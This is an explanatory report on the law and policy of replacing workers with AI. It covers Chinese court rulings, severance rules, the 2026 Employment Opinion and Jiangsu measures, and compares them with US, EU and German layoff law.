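The panels and courts followed similar reasoning, each step of which is open to dispute. They reasoned that the employer chose to adopt AI and could foresee the consequences, and that the contract had not become impossible to perform, so the business should bear the cost of the change.

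Companies don't always adopt AI freely. Liu's employer was responding to competition, and a mapping company that kept collecting data by hand might not have lasted long. Companies also usually choose to relocate or merge, yet the 1994 explanation counts both as objective changes. Free choice therefore can't distinguish adopting AI from merging, although Beijing's definition avoids the problem by counting only relocations that result from law or policy.

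The argument is stronger if it rests on the employer's control. An employer decides when to bring in AI, for which tasks and how fast, so it can plan for the people affected. *AI Layoff Compliance Explained*, a guide for employers by the translation firm CBL Translations, gives the example of a regulation that allows only fully automated companies to operate. An employer would not have that control under such a regulation.

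A harder case is a translation agency that never adopts AI but loses its customers to it. In Beijing, this loss would probably still count as ordinary business risk. Chen's approach might help the agency more because it leaves room for exceptions. She writes that the question "cannot be generalised" and depends on whether AI's takeover of a particular job in a particular industry has become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. However, her view appears in a comment on the case and is not legally binding.

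Whether anyone could foresee the change depends on when the contract began. Zhou started in late 2022, correcting language models that were supposed to improve. Liu started in 2009, when hardly anybody expected AI to collect map data. The Beijing panel avoided this problem by treating technological change in general as foreseeable, but an employer can then foresee nearly everything, which leaves the condition with little meaning. The problem hardly matters for recent contracts. 浙江日报 mentions a 2017 Shanghai dispute in which a company said its new system did in ten minutes what took a data analyst eight hours, so an employer that hired an analyst last year can't claim surprise.

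Wei's and Kang's contracts were plainly still possible to perform in some form, because one company wanted designers and the other still had a finance department. Liu's department no longer existed. "Impossible" can't be meant literally, though, because a company can always keep paying someone whose work it no longer needs. Under Beijing's definition, excessive cost is enough. But Liu cost the same after the software arrived and was expensive only compared with it, and it would be a stretch to call that plainly unfair to the employer.

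The last step is about fairness. Shi Guoqiang, the judge who handled Zhou's case, told 浙江日报 that capital and employees should share the gains from technology. That is reasonable, since the company keeps the savings for as long as the software runs. An employer could answer that employees already get a share through normal statutory severance pay, and that more expensive dismissals make it more cautious about hiring.

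A simpler argument rests on Article 41, which makes "major technological innovation" a ground for collective redundancy, as Shen Jianfeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, points out in 工人日报's *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？* (2026). Replacing workers with AI is such an innovation, so it belongs under Article 41, not Article 40(3), however fierce the competition is and whenever the contract began. This is the best reason for the rulings, and it also gives employers another lawful way to dismiss people.

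### Have employers won any of these cases?

No employer is widely known to have won an AI replacement case, but this is weak evidence about how employers usually fare. Courts and labour bureaus choose typical cases to give guidance, and Hangzhou released Zhou's just before International Workers' Day. Reporters from 浙江日报 found 12 disputes over AI replacement in the national database of judgments, involving workers such as data analysts, graphic designers and financial risk controllers. Chinese courts do not publish every judgment, and many disputes are settled, so an employer may well have won without attracting attention.

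An employer's chances of success probably vary by location. CBL Translations describes Beijing as strict, Shanghai as more lenient if market upheaval makes restructuring necessary, and Guangdong as somewhere in between. It sells legal services to employers and cites no AI case from Shanghai, so its comparison is at most weak evidence of where an employer might succeed.

### What a dismissal costs

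Severance pay under Article 47 is one month's salary for each full year of service. A remainder of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one adds half a month's salary. The monthly salary is the worker's average over the 12 months before the contract ended. If that average is more than three times the local average wage, the calculation uses three times the local average and at most 12 years of service. Under Article 87, an employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes twice this amount.

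An employee who earns 20,000 yuan a month, below the cap, and has worked for three years and four months is entitled to 3.5 months' salary. This is three months' salary for the three full years and half a month's for the extra four months.

| How the job ends | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful dismissal with 30 days' notice | 3.5 × 20,000 | 70,000 yuan |
| Lawful dismissal with a month's pay in place of notice | 70,000 + 20,000 | 90,000 yuan |
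| Unlawful dismissal | 2 × 70,000 | 140,000 yuan |

If the company has already paid 90,000 yuan and then loses in court, it owes another 50,000, provided the court also deducts the notice pay, as the figures in Zhou's case suggest. The company saves that much by not paying the employee's salary for two and a half months, before the cost of the software. Double severance helps someone who is out of work, but it will seldom make a company keep an employee it expects to replace permanently.

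Accepting a lower-paid job can also reduce an employee's future severance. If she agrees to 12,000 yuan a month and the company dismisses her a year later, it calculates severance for all her years of service from the lower salary.

Under Article 48, she can instead demand her job back. The employer must then continue the contract unless that has become impossible, in which case it pays the double severance. An employer that has abolished the post will argue that continuing is impossible. Accepting that argument would be awkward for the court, which may have just ruled that the contract could still be performed. Liu, Zhou, Wei and Kang all sought money, so their cases do not resolve the point.

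### Lawful ways to end or change the job

The Hangzhou court accepted that labour law "allows employers to undertake technological changes and upgrade their operations", as translated in The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026). An employer that no longer needs the old job has several options.

#### An agreed departure

Under Article 36, an employer and employee can end the contract by agreement at any time and for any reason. If the employer proposes it, it must pay normal severance. The employee in the example is unlikely to accept less than 70,000 yuan, and the company has little reason to pay more than 140,000, so they will probably settle in between. The rulings help her even if she never goes to court, because the company now has more reason to fear losing.

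A worker replaced by AI should be careful what she signs, because an employee who simply resigns gets no severance unless the employer has broken certain duties, such as paying wages on time. Some people negotiate for time as well as money. 新京报 describes Guo, a subtitle translator in Guangdong whose company handed both translation and checking to AI. She got a month to look for work while still employed.

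#### A transfer with training

Article 35 normally requires a written agreement to change someone's job. The Hangzhou court recommended retraining and reasonable reassignment, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese courts rule companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them with* (2026). In the advice published with Kang's case, the judge warned that a transfer must not be a disguised way of pushing someone out and must not bring a large pay cut or a much heavier workload. JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, says it has helped thousands of customer service staff move to new or upgraded roles. One of them, Yuchen, had answered customers for nearly ten years and now corrects the chatbot's answers.

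An employer will have difficulty dismissing an employee who turns down a fair transfer. Article 40(3) requires a major change in objective circumstances, and if adopting AI is not such a change, her refusal does not make it one. CBL Translations advises employers to include a contract clause allowing reasonable reassignment after a technological upgrade. This may help, but Article 26 invalidates terms by which an employer denies workers their rights, so a clause letting the company cut pay at will would probably be invalid.

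An employer might instead argue that a worker is incompetent because she can't use the new software. Article 40(2) allows dismissal for incompetence only if she is still incompetent after training or a transfer. A worker who does her job as well as before is not incompetent just because a machine can do it faster.

#### Letting the contract expire

A fixed-term contract ends on its expiry date, and the employer needs no reason not to renew it. The employer owes normal severance unless it offered to renew on the same or better terms and the employee declined. If the employee in the example had started on a three-year contract, the company could have let her go when it expired by paying 60,000 yuan in severance.

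An employer can usually let a worker's fixed-term contract expire only once. Under Article 14, an employee who wants to stay can generally insist on an open-ended contract after two consecutive fixed-term contracts or ten years of service. Kang had an open-ended contract. If Article 42 protects an employee, for example during pregnancy, the contract continues until the protection ends.

### Collective redundancy under Article 41

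Article 41 allows a company to dismiss people because of a change of product, a *major technological innovation* or a new way of doing business. It applies if the company needs to cut at least 20 jobs, or fewer than 20 that make up at least 10% of its staff. The company has to take these steps:

1. It changes employees' contracts where it can, for example by moving them to other work, and finds that it still has too many people.
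2. It explains the situation to the trade union or all employees 30 days in advance and listens to their opinions.
3. It reports its plan to the labour authority.
4. It gives priority in keeping their jobs to people with long fixed-term or open-ended contracts, and to those who are a family's only earner and support children or elderly relatives.

If the company hires again within six months, it must tell the people it dismissed and prefer them over equally good candidates. Dismissed workers receive the normal severance. The article requires the company to report to the labour authority but not to get its approval, though few companies will want to go ahead if the authority objects.

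Article 41 considerably narrows the effect of the rulings. *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) cites a statement by the Hangzhou court that companies cannot unilaterally lay off staff or cut their pay because of technological progress. That statement is too broad if taken literally, because Article 41 allows such layoffs if enough people lose their jobs. Taylor Wessing also names Article 41 as a lawful alternative to Article 40(3).

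Because of these thresholds, the law protects an employee best when she is one of a few people whom a large company wants to replace. A company with 300 employees can use Article 41 if it replaces 20 support staff but not if it replaces 12, because 12 is less than 20 and only 4% of the workforce. As the article is worded, a studio with ten employees could use it to dismiss a single illustrator, since one person is 10% of its staff. Zhou's employer could not have used it to dismiss Zhou alone unless it had ten or fewer employees.

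Few companies seem to have used AI to justify redundancies. Yu Yue, a lawyer at the firm Dacheng in Beijing, told 工人日报 that the standards are unclear, the procedure is strict and the costs are high. The statute does not specify whether a chatbot subscription counts as a "major" innovation. For 40 people like the employee in the example, normal severance would be 2.8 million yuan, and the employer would owe 5.6 million if a court found the redundancies unlawful. Until a court upholds redundancies justified by AI, cautious employers will probably prefer to negotiate.

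### What the published cases can and cannot do

Typical cases do not bind other courts, so Swezey goes too far in calling the Beijing case a "precedent". Beijing's definition of objective circumstances is local guidance, and a court in Chengdu may start from the 1994 explanation and reach a different result. The cases still influence arbitrators and judges, who have reason to follow a decision that their superiors have held up as an example. Employees can also cite them to the personnel department.

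An employee has to bring a claim to benefit from any of this, which takes time and money. Zhou lost his job in January 2025, and the court published its ruling in his favour 15 months later. He is 35, an age at which many Chinese technology companies consider applicants too old. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, said in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* that the state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. The Employment Opinion encourages companies to try a buffer period before job losses caused by AI, but it gives employees no right to one.

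Many people whom AI replaces have no employment contract that a court could protect:

- Freelancers and other contractors work under ordinary civil contracts. Wu Weibin, an actor who had appeared in more than 100 short dramas in two and a half years, ran out of work after February 2026 as studios turned to AI-generated ones. An actor hired for one production at a time has no dismissal to challenge when the next studio doesn't call.
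- Couriers and drivers who work through apps are in the same position, unless a court finds that the platform really employs them. Some regions are extending insurance for work injuries to them, which does not help if a delivery robot takes over the route.
- Part-timers, who work up to 24 hours a week for an employer and are mostly paid by the hour, can lose their jobs at any time without severance under Article 71.
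- Agency workers have a contract with the agency and not with the company that uses them. When there is no work, the agency may pay them as little as the local minimum wage until their contract ends.

Companies may respond to the rulings by using more of these arrangements. Li Qiang, a vice-president of the recruitment company Zhaopin, expects that perhaps only 40% of jobs, the core and technical ones, will remain full-time.

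The largest group affected may be people who are never hired. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security, told 新京报 that companies may also adjust to AI by freezing recruitment or creating fewer posts. In the academy's data on job advertisements in 300 cities, demand for sales, administrative, finance and legal staff fell by 10% to 30% in the first eight months of 2025 compared with a year earlier. A weak economy could account for part of the fall. If a company cuts its yearly intake of trainee accountants from ten to two, it has dismissed nobody, and the eight who would have been hired have no claim against it under the Labour Contract Law.

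## The government's 2026 plan to slow job losses

The Employment Opinion of October 2026 deals with the stages before a dismissal, while the courts step in only afterwards. The Opinion directs officials to steer AI towards some jobs and away from others, check certain projects for their effect on employment, and help people who lose work.

The Opinion took a long time to prepare. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI Plus" policy, which promotes AI throughout the economy, called for stronger assessment of employment risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document*. The labour ministry announced a separate document on AI and jobs in January 2026. In the meantime the State Council Leading Group on Employment Promotion and Labor Protection, a committee of ministries, issued its *Action Plan for Stabilizing, Expanding and Improving the Quality of Jobs* (2026), dated 30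 April. The plan requires employment impact assessments for major projects and policies, according to China Daily (2026). A five-year employment plan followed in June.

### What the 18 tasks cover

Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that the guidelines set out 18 tasks in six areas. Most of the tasks concern new jobs, training and public services, and only two or three could slow a company's job cuts.

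- **Job creation (points 1 to 4).** Eastern regions develop the core AI industry, while central and western regions take on data labelling and the manufacture of smart devices. Small firms get support, and the state recognises new occupations.
- **Upgrading existing industries (points 5 to 7).** Factories and farms should have people and machines work together. Points 6 and 7 contain the measures against job losses.
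- **Skills (points 8 and 9).** Universities add AI courses, and local governments train graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed.
- **Employment services (points 10 to 12).** Officials use AI to find people who qualify for help, and they support workers whom AI has displaced.
- **Rights, social insurance and pay (points 13 to 15).** Officials act against algorithms that discriminate in hiring, and extend insurance for people without a regular employer.
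- **Monitoring (points 16 to 18).** Ministries share data, survey AI's effects on jobs and prepare for large-scale unemployment.

Some of these tasks offer workers less than they seem to. China recognised 72 new occupations in the past five years and another 11 so far in 2026, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). Official recognition lets workers such as "AI trainers" earn a recognised certificate, but it doesn't guarantee them a job.

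Point 12 offers help to displaced workers who qualify under existing rules. To draw unemployment insurance, 新京报 explains, a person must have paid in for a year, must have lost the job involuntarily, and must register as unemployed and look for work. A freelance illustrator who never paid in gets nothing. Training varies from city to city. Shanghai offers a 40-hour course for "AI promoters", at most half of it online. The course might teach an office clerk to use the software, but it is unlikely to make her an engineer. Shenzhen ties training more closely to vacancies. To get the city's backing to lead a training network, a company must be able to bring in at least five other firms, and the network must offer at least 300 jobs.

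### Which jobs AI should take first

Point 6 gives priority to using AI in jobs that are dangerous or short of labour. In labour-intensive industries, officials should be cautious about the scope, intensity and pace of its use, and minimise its impact on workers.

These two instructions can conflict within a single factory. Clothing manufacture is labour-intensive, but Lou Lingtong, who runs a robotics company in Zhejiang, told 新京报 that clothing factories constantly need new people because workers retire or leave. Either instruction could therefore apply to a robot that sews collars. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* translates the first instruction as covering "sectors" with labour shortages, which would make the conflict hard to resolve. The Chinese text, as 凤凰网 reprinted it, uses the word for posts (岗位). Under that wording, an official could support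 robots for the collar seams that nobody wants to sew and still discourage the factory from automating the cutting room, where all the posts are filled.

The official would have to do this by persuasion, or through subsidies and project approvals, because point 6 gives nobody the power to stop a factory from buying robots. The text also doesn't define "labour-intensive industry". Call centres employ many people and use little machinery, but officials who take the term to mean factories and building sites may not count them.

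### The buffer period

The best-known measure in the Opinion is the "unemployment buffer period" (失业缓冲期). When companies introduce AI on a large scale, they should tell the affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. The instruction is very weak, because the state only encourages companies to explore establishing such a system.

新京报 points out that the Opinion sets neither a uniform length for the buffer nor a standard for pay during it. Suppose a company plans to replace 80 support staff with a chatbot on 1 June. It could tell them on 1 March, retrain them in April and May, and pay full wages throughout. But nothing in the text would stop it from telling them on 25 May and sending them a list of recruitment websites.

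A buffer period could start much earlier than the statutory 30 days' notice, before the company has decided whom to dismiss. It also includes help for workers, which matters more than when they receive notice. Liang Zheng, who heads an AI governance centre at Tsinghua University, told the Beijing News (新京报) that companies should retrain people while they introduce AI, so that as many as possible can stay. A large retailer can do this more easily than an agency with twelve translators and no other jobs to offer.

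Employers also have reasons not to tell staff that AI will replace them. Courts have treated such replacement as the company's own choice, so a letter announcing it would be useful evidence for the employee in a later dispute. Staff with good prospects elsewhere may leave before the software works. The Opinion gives employers no subsidy, protection from claims or other benefit in return for accepting these risks.

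### Required, encouraged or left open

Chinese policy documents seldom use a word for "shall". A plain verb such as "carry out" is an instruction to the officials responsible, while "encourage" and "explore" leave the decision to others.

| Measure | Key wording | Strength | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment of AI projects in "market access" fields that may hit jobs hard | Carry out during project review (同步开展) | Required | Reviewing authorities |
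| Help with job changes for workers affected by these projects | Must coordinate (要统筹做好) | Required | Government departments |
| Special survey of AI's effects on jobs | Carry out (开展) | Required | Government |
| Emergency plans for AI-related unemployment | Draw up (制定) | Required | Government |
| AI first in dangerous or understaffed jobs | Give priority (优先) | A direction without a test | Government |
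| Caution in labour-intensive industries | Handle prudently (稳慎把握) | A direction without a test | Government |
| Risk assessment of other AI projects | In light of actual conditions (结合实际) | Discretionary | Government |
| Buffer period | Encourage to explore (鼓励探索) | Encouraged | Companies |
| Software that finds people who qualify for help | Explore building (探索构建) | To be explored | Government |

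"Required" in this table means that superiors can hold officials to account. The Opinion alone doesn't give a worker grounds to sue a county for skipping an assessment. It also sets no budget, deadline or penalty, so whether even the required tasks get done depends on how seriously each province takes them.

### When a project needs an employment risk assessment

Point 7 requires an employment risk assessment for AI projects in "market access" fields that could have a large impact on employment. 新京报 notes that the text lists no industries and sets no threshold for a large impact, and warns against reading the point as a new approval requirement for every AI project.

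The Opinion doesn't define market access (市场准入) either. In Chinese economic policy, the term refers to the conditions for entering a line of business, which sometimes include getting permission. The most natural reading is that officials would add the assessment to a review they already carry out.

On that reading, a company that needs permission to run driverless taxis would probably have to go through an assessment, because there are many taxi drivers and the vehicles do their whole job. An insurer that buys a chatbot to replace 200 claims clerks probably would not, because no authority reviews the purchase. A city could still choose to examine the purchase under the looser clause on other projects, if it learned of it in time. This is a serious gap because companies need no permit to automate much of the office work that language models can take over, so the assessments may miss many of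 the job losses that worry people most.

Employment assessments predate the Opinion. A central policy document called for them in 2024 for major policies, major projects and decisions about where to locate industry, and the national five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 repeats the call. 澎湃新闻's *深观察｜促进高质量充分就业* (2026) says they are becoming a "hard threshold" for all macroeconomic policy, but the practice in one county suggests a more modest role.

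#### An assessment in Tiantai

Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang province, had assessed 13 major projects by the end of November 2025, according to 新京报. One was a platform for running a "virtual power plant", which coordinates many small generators, batteries and electricity users so they work like a single power station.

1. The developer of a project first submits its own assessment.
2. The county's human resources department then makes a professional assessment. It looks at the number of posts, how stable they will be, what workers will earn and how well they are protected.
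3. If necessary, the department brings in experts and other authorities for a third-party review.
4. The findings go into the decision on the project. For the power platform, the assessors found that the developer would have difficulty registering a company locally and that the project would do too little for employment. The county put it on hold.

The platform failed because it would bring Tiantai too few jobs, and there is no sign that it threatened existing ones. For another project, which would improve basic services for connected devices, the assessors found that work such as AI data modelling would depend on specialists from elsewhere, and the department began to look into training local people. Both results are sensible local economic policy, but the assessors did not test in either case whether a machine should take over someone's work.

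Assessors would have to count job losses as well as gains. Suppose a company wants to operate 300 driverless delivery vans in a county where 240 people now drive delivery vans. It promises 40 new jobs in a control room and a workshop, and 15 of these would suit former drivers after three months' training. The developer might well stress the 40 new jobs on its form. A good assessment would show a net loss of 200 jobs and 225 drivers in need of other work, and whether the losses would come before the training ended. The Opinion would still leave officials to decide whether 200 jobs is a "large" impact. They would also have to decide what to do if it is, because point 7 mentions help for the workers but no power to refuse the project.

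### Jiangsu's minimum share of human work

Jiangsu, a rich manufacturing province north of Shanghai, went further than the central government a month earlier. According to 新京报, measures it issued in September 2026 include exploring a minimum rate of human participation in labour-intensive industries, along with a buffer period and a survey of AI's effects on jobs. The province has not published a figure for the minimum.

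A minimum would be hard even to define. Take a packing plant with 40 workers and 60 robots:

| Method | Calculation | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 40 of 100 "workers" | 40% |
| Daily hours, with people working 8 and robots 20 | 320 of 1,520 | 21% |
| Boxes, if robots pack nine in ten | 1 of 10 | 10% |

This plant would either easily meet a 30% minimum or fall far short of it, depending on the method. A company could also meet a headcount rule by keeping people on with little to do, or avoid it by building its next plant in Anhui. A minimum has some appeal for a town that depends on one factory, since it would at least slow the change. But Jiangsu would probably need a regulation from its provincial legislature to impose one on companies.

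The province has put little emphasis on the minimum. 新华网's *江苏端出高质量就业“大礼包”* (2026), a long account of the 19 measures reprinted from the provincial newspaper, does not mention it. The article focuses on training, with a target of three million subsidised places over five years, a million of them in AI.

江苏省人民政府办公厅's *江苏省“十五五”促进高质量充分就业规划* (2026), published on 5 December, makes employment impact part of Jiangsu's social stability risk assessment. Chinese authorities use this assessment to consider whether a decision might cause unrest, and officials already take it seriously. Jiangsu also plans to be cautious about policies that would clearly shrink employment, and to watch job adverts, utility use, lending and wage payments for early signs of trouble. The plan cites the national and provincial five-year plans as its basis. No ministry appears to have issued detailed rules for carrying out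 the Employment Opinion by 5 December.

### Can China spread AI and protect jobs?

The AI Plus policy of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% use of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The government has not relaxed them. Two days before the Employment Opinion came out, a headline on 每经网 (2026) reported that the general offices of the Communist Party and the State Council were calling for full implementation of AI Plus across all industries.

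The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs* describes the June employment plan as a political hedge, an admission that winning the AI race could put many people out of work. The wording of the policies supports this suspicion. AI Plus has percentages and dates, while the Employment Opinion has neither, and officials usually put measurable targets first. The Opinion also urges caution in the industries where automation could save the most in wages.

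Officials say that developing technology responsibly and improving employment support each other. At a press conference on 10 October, Li Zhong, a vice minister of human resources and social security, promised both. 邱超奕 (2026) defends this view in *人工智能越来越强,咱们的“饭碗”还端得稳吗？*, arguing that when steam engines replaced horse-drawn carriages and assembly lines replaced workshops, new demand created more work than the machines had taken. The commentary adds that China gained 12.67 million urban jobs in 2025.

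The official count of new urban jobs is weaker evidence than it seems because it doesn't deduct people who have been laid off. It adds up people who have found work and deducts those who have retired or died, so someone who loses an office job and becomes a courier adds one to the total.

A better reply to the critics is that the AI Plus target measures how widely AI is used, not how many workers it replaces. If every nurse in China had an AI assistant on her phone, the percentage would rise without anyone losing a job. The workforce is also ageing, and some factories can't fill their vacancies. Spreading AI and slowing job losses are compatible aims wherever AI helps people work or does jobs that nobody wants. They conflict where AI can do the work more cheaply than people who want to keep their jobs. In those cases, the Opinion offers advice on the pace of change and some help after jobs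 are lost.

Even if new jobs eventually outnumber the old ones, a 48-year-old bookkeeper may not be able to get one of them. The economist Cai Fang accepts that disruption is inevitable. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, he recommends improving social welfare and reforming household registration, the system that ties many public services to a person's official home town. This would particularly help migrant workers, because losing a job is worse for a family that is not fully entitled to services where it lives. The Opinion extends insurance for flexible workers but does not change household registration.

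### What the employment data show

No published figure shows how many jobs AI has destroyed or created in China. Most of the available figures count job adverts, which are quick to collect but show what employers say they want rather than whom they hire or dismiss.

The most striking figure comes from the recruitment platform Maimai, where Xinhua reports that new AI-related adverts in the "new economy" rose by 789% between January and July 2026 compared with a year earlier. Maimai is only one platform, popular with technology workers, and the report gives no starting number, so the percentage doesn't show how many adverts were added. 经济日报's *聚焦重点群体稳就业* (2026) adds that AI-related posts made up over 90% of Baidu's campus recruitment and that Xiaomi's demand for such staff rose by half. Baidu is an AI company, so its hiring is a poor guide to the job prospects of, for example, a history graduate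 in Henan.

PwC's *2026全球人工智能就业晴雨表* (2026) draws on more than a billion job adverts from six continents, including mainland China. It classes 22% of advertised posts as jobs where AI takes over routine work and leaves the specialist work to people, and 52% as jobs where AI handles the complex work, which lowers the expertise required. The second group may be easier to enter but could also pay less, since more people can do the work. In the junior jobs most exposed to AI, employers increasingly want skills such as leadership that they used to expect only of senior staff. PwC also finds that the most productive adopters of AI are hiring, but it advises companies on adopting AI and so may have an interest in that finding.

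Urban unemployment averaged 5.2% in 2025, below the government's ceiling of 5.5%, according to China Daily. But the survey behind this rate counts anyone who worked at least an hour that week as employed, so accountants who turn to driving or part-time work would barely affect it. The rate also cannot separate job losses caused by AI from those caused by weak demand or trade disputes.

Researchers have the same difficulty. 李力行 and 王安琪 (2026) review the evidence in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* and conclude that the effects depend on whether firms really adopt AI, which tasks it replaces or assists, and how firms reorganise. They call for better measurement of actual adoption and more research on young and junior employees. The special survey in point 17 of the Opinion could supply some of this, if the government publishes the results.

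The policy is also weakest for young people, because a buffer period does not help those whom firms never hire. A company with 200 clerks that loses 15% of them each year and replaces none will have about 123 after three years, without needing a buffer period. If the Opinion makes dismissals slower or more expensive, firms may have more reason to cut jobs by not replacing people who leave.

The education ministry estimated a record 12.7 million new graduates in 2026, and Caixin Global (2026) lists weak youth hiring among the problems behind the June employment plan. So far the government's main response has been to create jobs itself. Under the April action plan, state-owned companies are to raise campus recruitment by more than five percentage points, and Jiangsu promises 200,000 policy-supported jobs for graduates every year until 2030. These jobs don't restore the junior positions in private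 firms where accountants, designers and programmers used to learn their trade.

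## Western law on layoffs caused by AI

In the United States, Germany, France and China, a company with 300 employees at a single site may lawfully replace its 40-person customer support team with a chatbot. The four countries differ in how long the company must wait, whom it must consult and how much it must pay.

### The United States: no reason needed

Under at-will employment, either side can end the job at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or statute provides otherwise. A company that replaces 40 people with software because it is cheaper doesn't have to tell them why. It can't choose whom to dismiss by race, sex or age, or dismiss someone for reporting a crime. Montana is the only US state that generally requires good cause for dismissal after probation. Union contracts usually require it too, but only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union.

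No federal law requires severance pay. Many companies offer some in return for a promise not to sue. In a group layoff, workers aged 40 or over must get 45 days to consider such an offer if it would waive their age discrimination claims.

The main US federal law on layoffs is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988, or WARN Act. According to *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025), from SHRM, an association of personnel managers, the act requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of layoffs affecting at least 50 workers at one location. Unless the employer is closing a whole site or unit, the requirement normally applies only if those workers also make up at least a third of the site's staff. An employer that fails to give notice owes each worker up to 60 days' back pay and benefits, but doesn't have to give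 the worker the job back.

With 40 layoffs, the company is below the federal threshold. Some states have their own versions of the Act, with different results for the same team:

- **New York** requires 90 days' notice from employers with 50 or more employees. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, explain that a mass layoff means at least 25 people who make up 33% of the site, or at least 250 people. Forty out of 300 is only 13%. But closing an "operating unit" with 25 or more jobs also requires notice, and a support department looks like such a unit, so the company probably has to give the 90 days.
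- **California** requires 60 days' notice if an employer lays off 50 or more people within 30 days at a facility with at least 75. The support team gets no notice.

### New York's question about automation

Since March 2025, New York's WARN form has included a checkbox for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to their layoffs. Those who tick it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none reported AI, according to the National Law Review. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) lists Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among these companies, all three of which have discussed adopting AI tools.

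According to the National Law Review, either AI isn't contributing to mass layoffs in New York or companies aren't reporting it. National figures make the first explanation hard to believe. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts attributed to AI between January and November 2026, or 21% of all cuts (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The count for the same months of 2025 was 54,694.

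But Challenger's count also depends on the reasons employers give, so neither number measures how many people AI has replaced. An executive may prefer to tell investors that layoffs are due to AI rather than falling sales, and still leave the AI box empty on a form that former employees and reporters can read.

Gutstein and Uddin describe the form's checkbox as mandatory, but Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until employers get clear guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer.

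### American bills of 2025 and 2026

Most of the new American proposals on AI layoffs would collect information. They don't require an employer to justify replacing anyone.

| Measure | What employers would report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs in a WARN notice relate to AI or other technological change | In force since 1 October 2026 |
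| California, SB 951 | Which jobs and tasks AI takes over in a mass layoff | Signed 30 September 2026, not yet in force |
| New York, AI Labor Information Act | AI's effects on hiring, layoffs, hours and tasks, every year | Passed in June 2026, apparently still unsigned |
| Federal, AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs | Introduced in both chambers, not passed |

Under California's SB 951, a layoff notice must include the statement "This notice is for a technology displacement" if AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs. The employer must also report how many jobs it is cutting for this reason, what those workers did and what type of system is replacing them. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a note by the law firm Littler, says the thresholds, notice period and penalties stay the same. Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date, but the enacted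 text doesn't include that date, so the law should take effect on 1 January like most California statutes.

An earlier draft of the bill would have protected the support team much more. That draft, which GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) summarizes alongside the enacted text, required 90 days' notice once automation affected 25 workers or 25% of the workforce. During those 90 days, the employer could not have discharged the affected workers and would have had to give them priority for its other vacancies. The draft also required a notice when a company stopped hiring for a job because of AI. The final version only requires a state agency to report on such hiring freezes by January 2028. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill over compliance costs and penalties.

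In late August, the sponsors of New York's AI Labor Information Act were still asking Governor Hochul to sign it. Bills the legislature passed in June may remain undecided until the end of December, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

US Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act on 5 November 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the totals. Three House members introduced a version in June 2026. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts the Senate bill among six bills on AI and jobs from the year to March 2026. None appears to have become law.

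### Europe: a reason, and a long conversation first

The EU regulates the procedure for large layoffs and leaves the reasons mostly to its member states. The Collective Redundancies Directive of 1998 applies to dismissals for reasons unrelated to the individual worker. Countries choose between two thresholds. One is at least 20 dismissals within 90 days, whatever the size of the workplace. The other counts dismissals within 30 days and depends on the number of employees:

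- 10 dismissals at a workplace with 21 to 99 employees;
- 10% of the staff at one with 100 to 299;
- 30 dismissals at one with 300 or more.

The 40 layoffs exceed both thresholds. The company must give the workers' representatives its reasons in writing and consult them in good time to seek agreement on how to avoid or soften the cuts. It must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally can't take effect until 30 days after that notice. The directive does not require severance pay, and it lets the company go ahead if the talks fail.

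#### Germany

Germany's Protection Against Dismissal Act requires employers to have a reason for dismissing anyone who has worked for six months in a business with more than ten staff. Replacing a team with software can qualify as one of the permitted reasons, "urgent operational requirements". Courts check only whether the decision to automate was plainly irrational or arbitrary, not whether it was wise. The employer must still prove that the work has gone, for example by showing that a chatbot handles the calls and the remaining staff aren't doing unpaid overtime.

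It must also offer employees suitable vacancies, including jobs they could do after reasonable retraining. If it is cutting only some of several comparable jobs, it must choose whom to dismiss based on length of service, age, dependants and severe disability. So if 25 other people on the site do similar work, it may have to keep an older support agent and dismiss a younger colleague from another department.

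The notice period increases with length of service and reaches seven months after 20 years. Employees have no general right to severance, but half a month's pay per year of service is a common starting point for settlements. An employee has three weeks to sue. If she wins, her employment continues and she gets her lost wages, although a court can end the contract and award her compensation if the two sides can no longer work together. Most cases end in a settlement.

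#### Works councils

A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them within a company. In Germany, an employer must hear its works council's views before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void. Since 2021, the law has also expressly required employers to inform and consult the council when they plan to use AI in work processes, and has let the council bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

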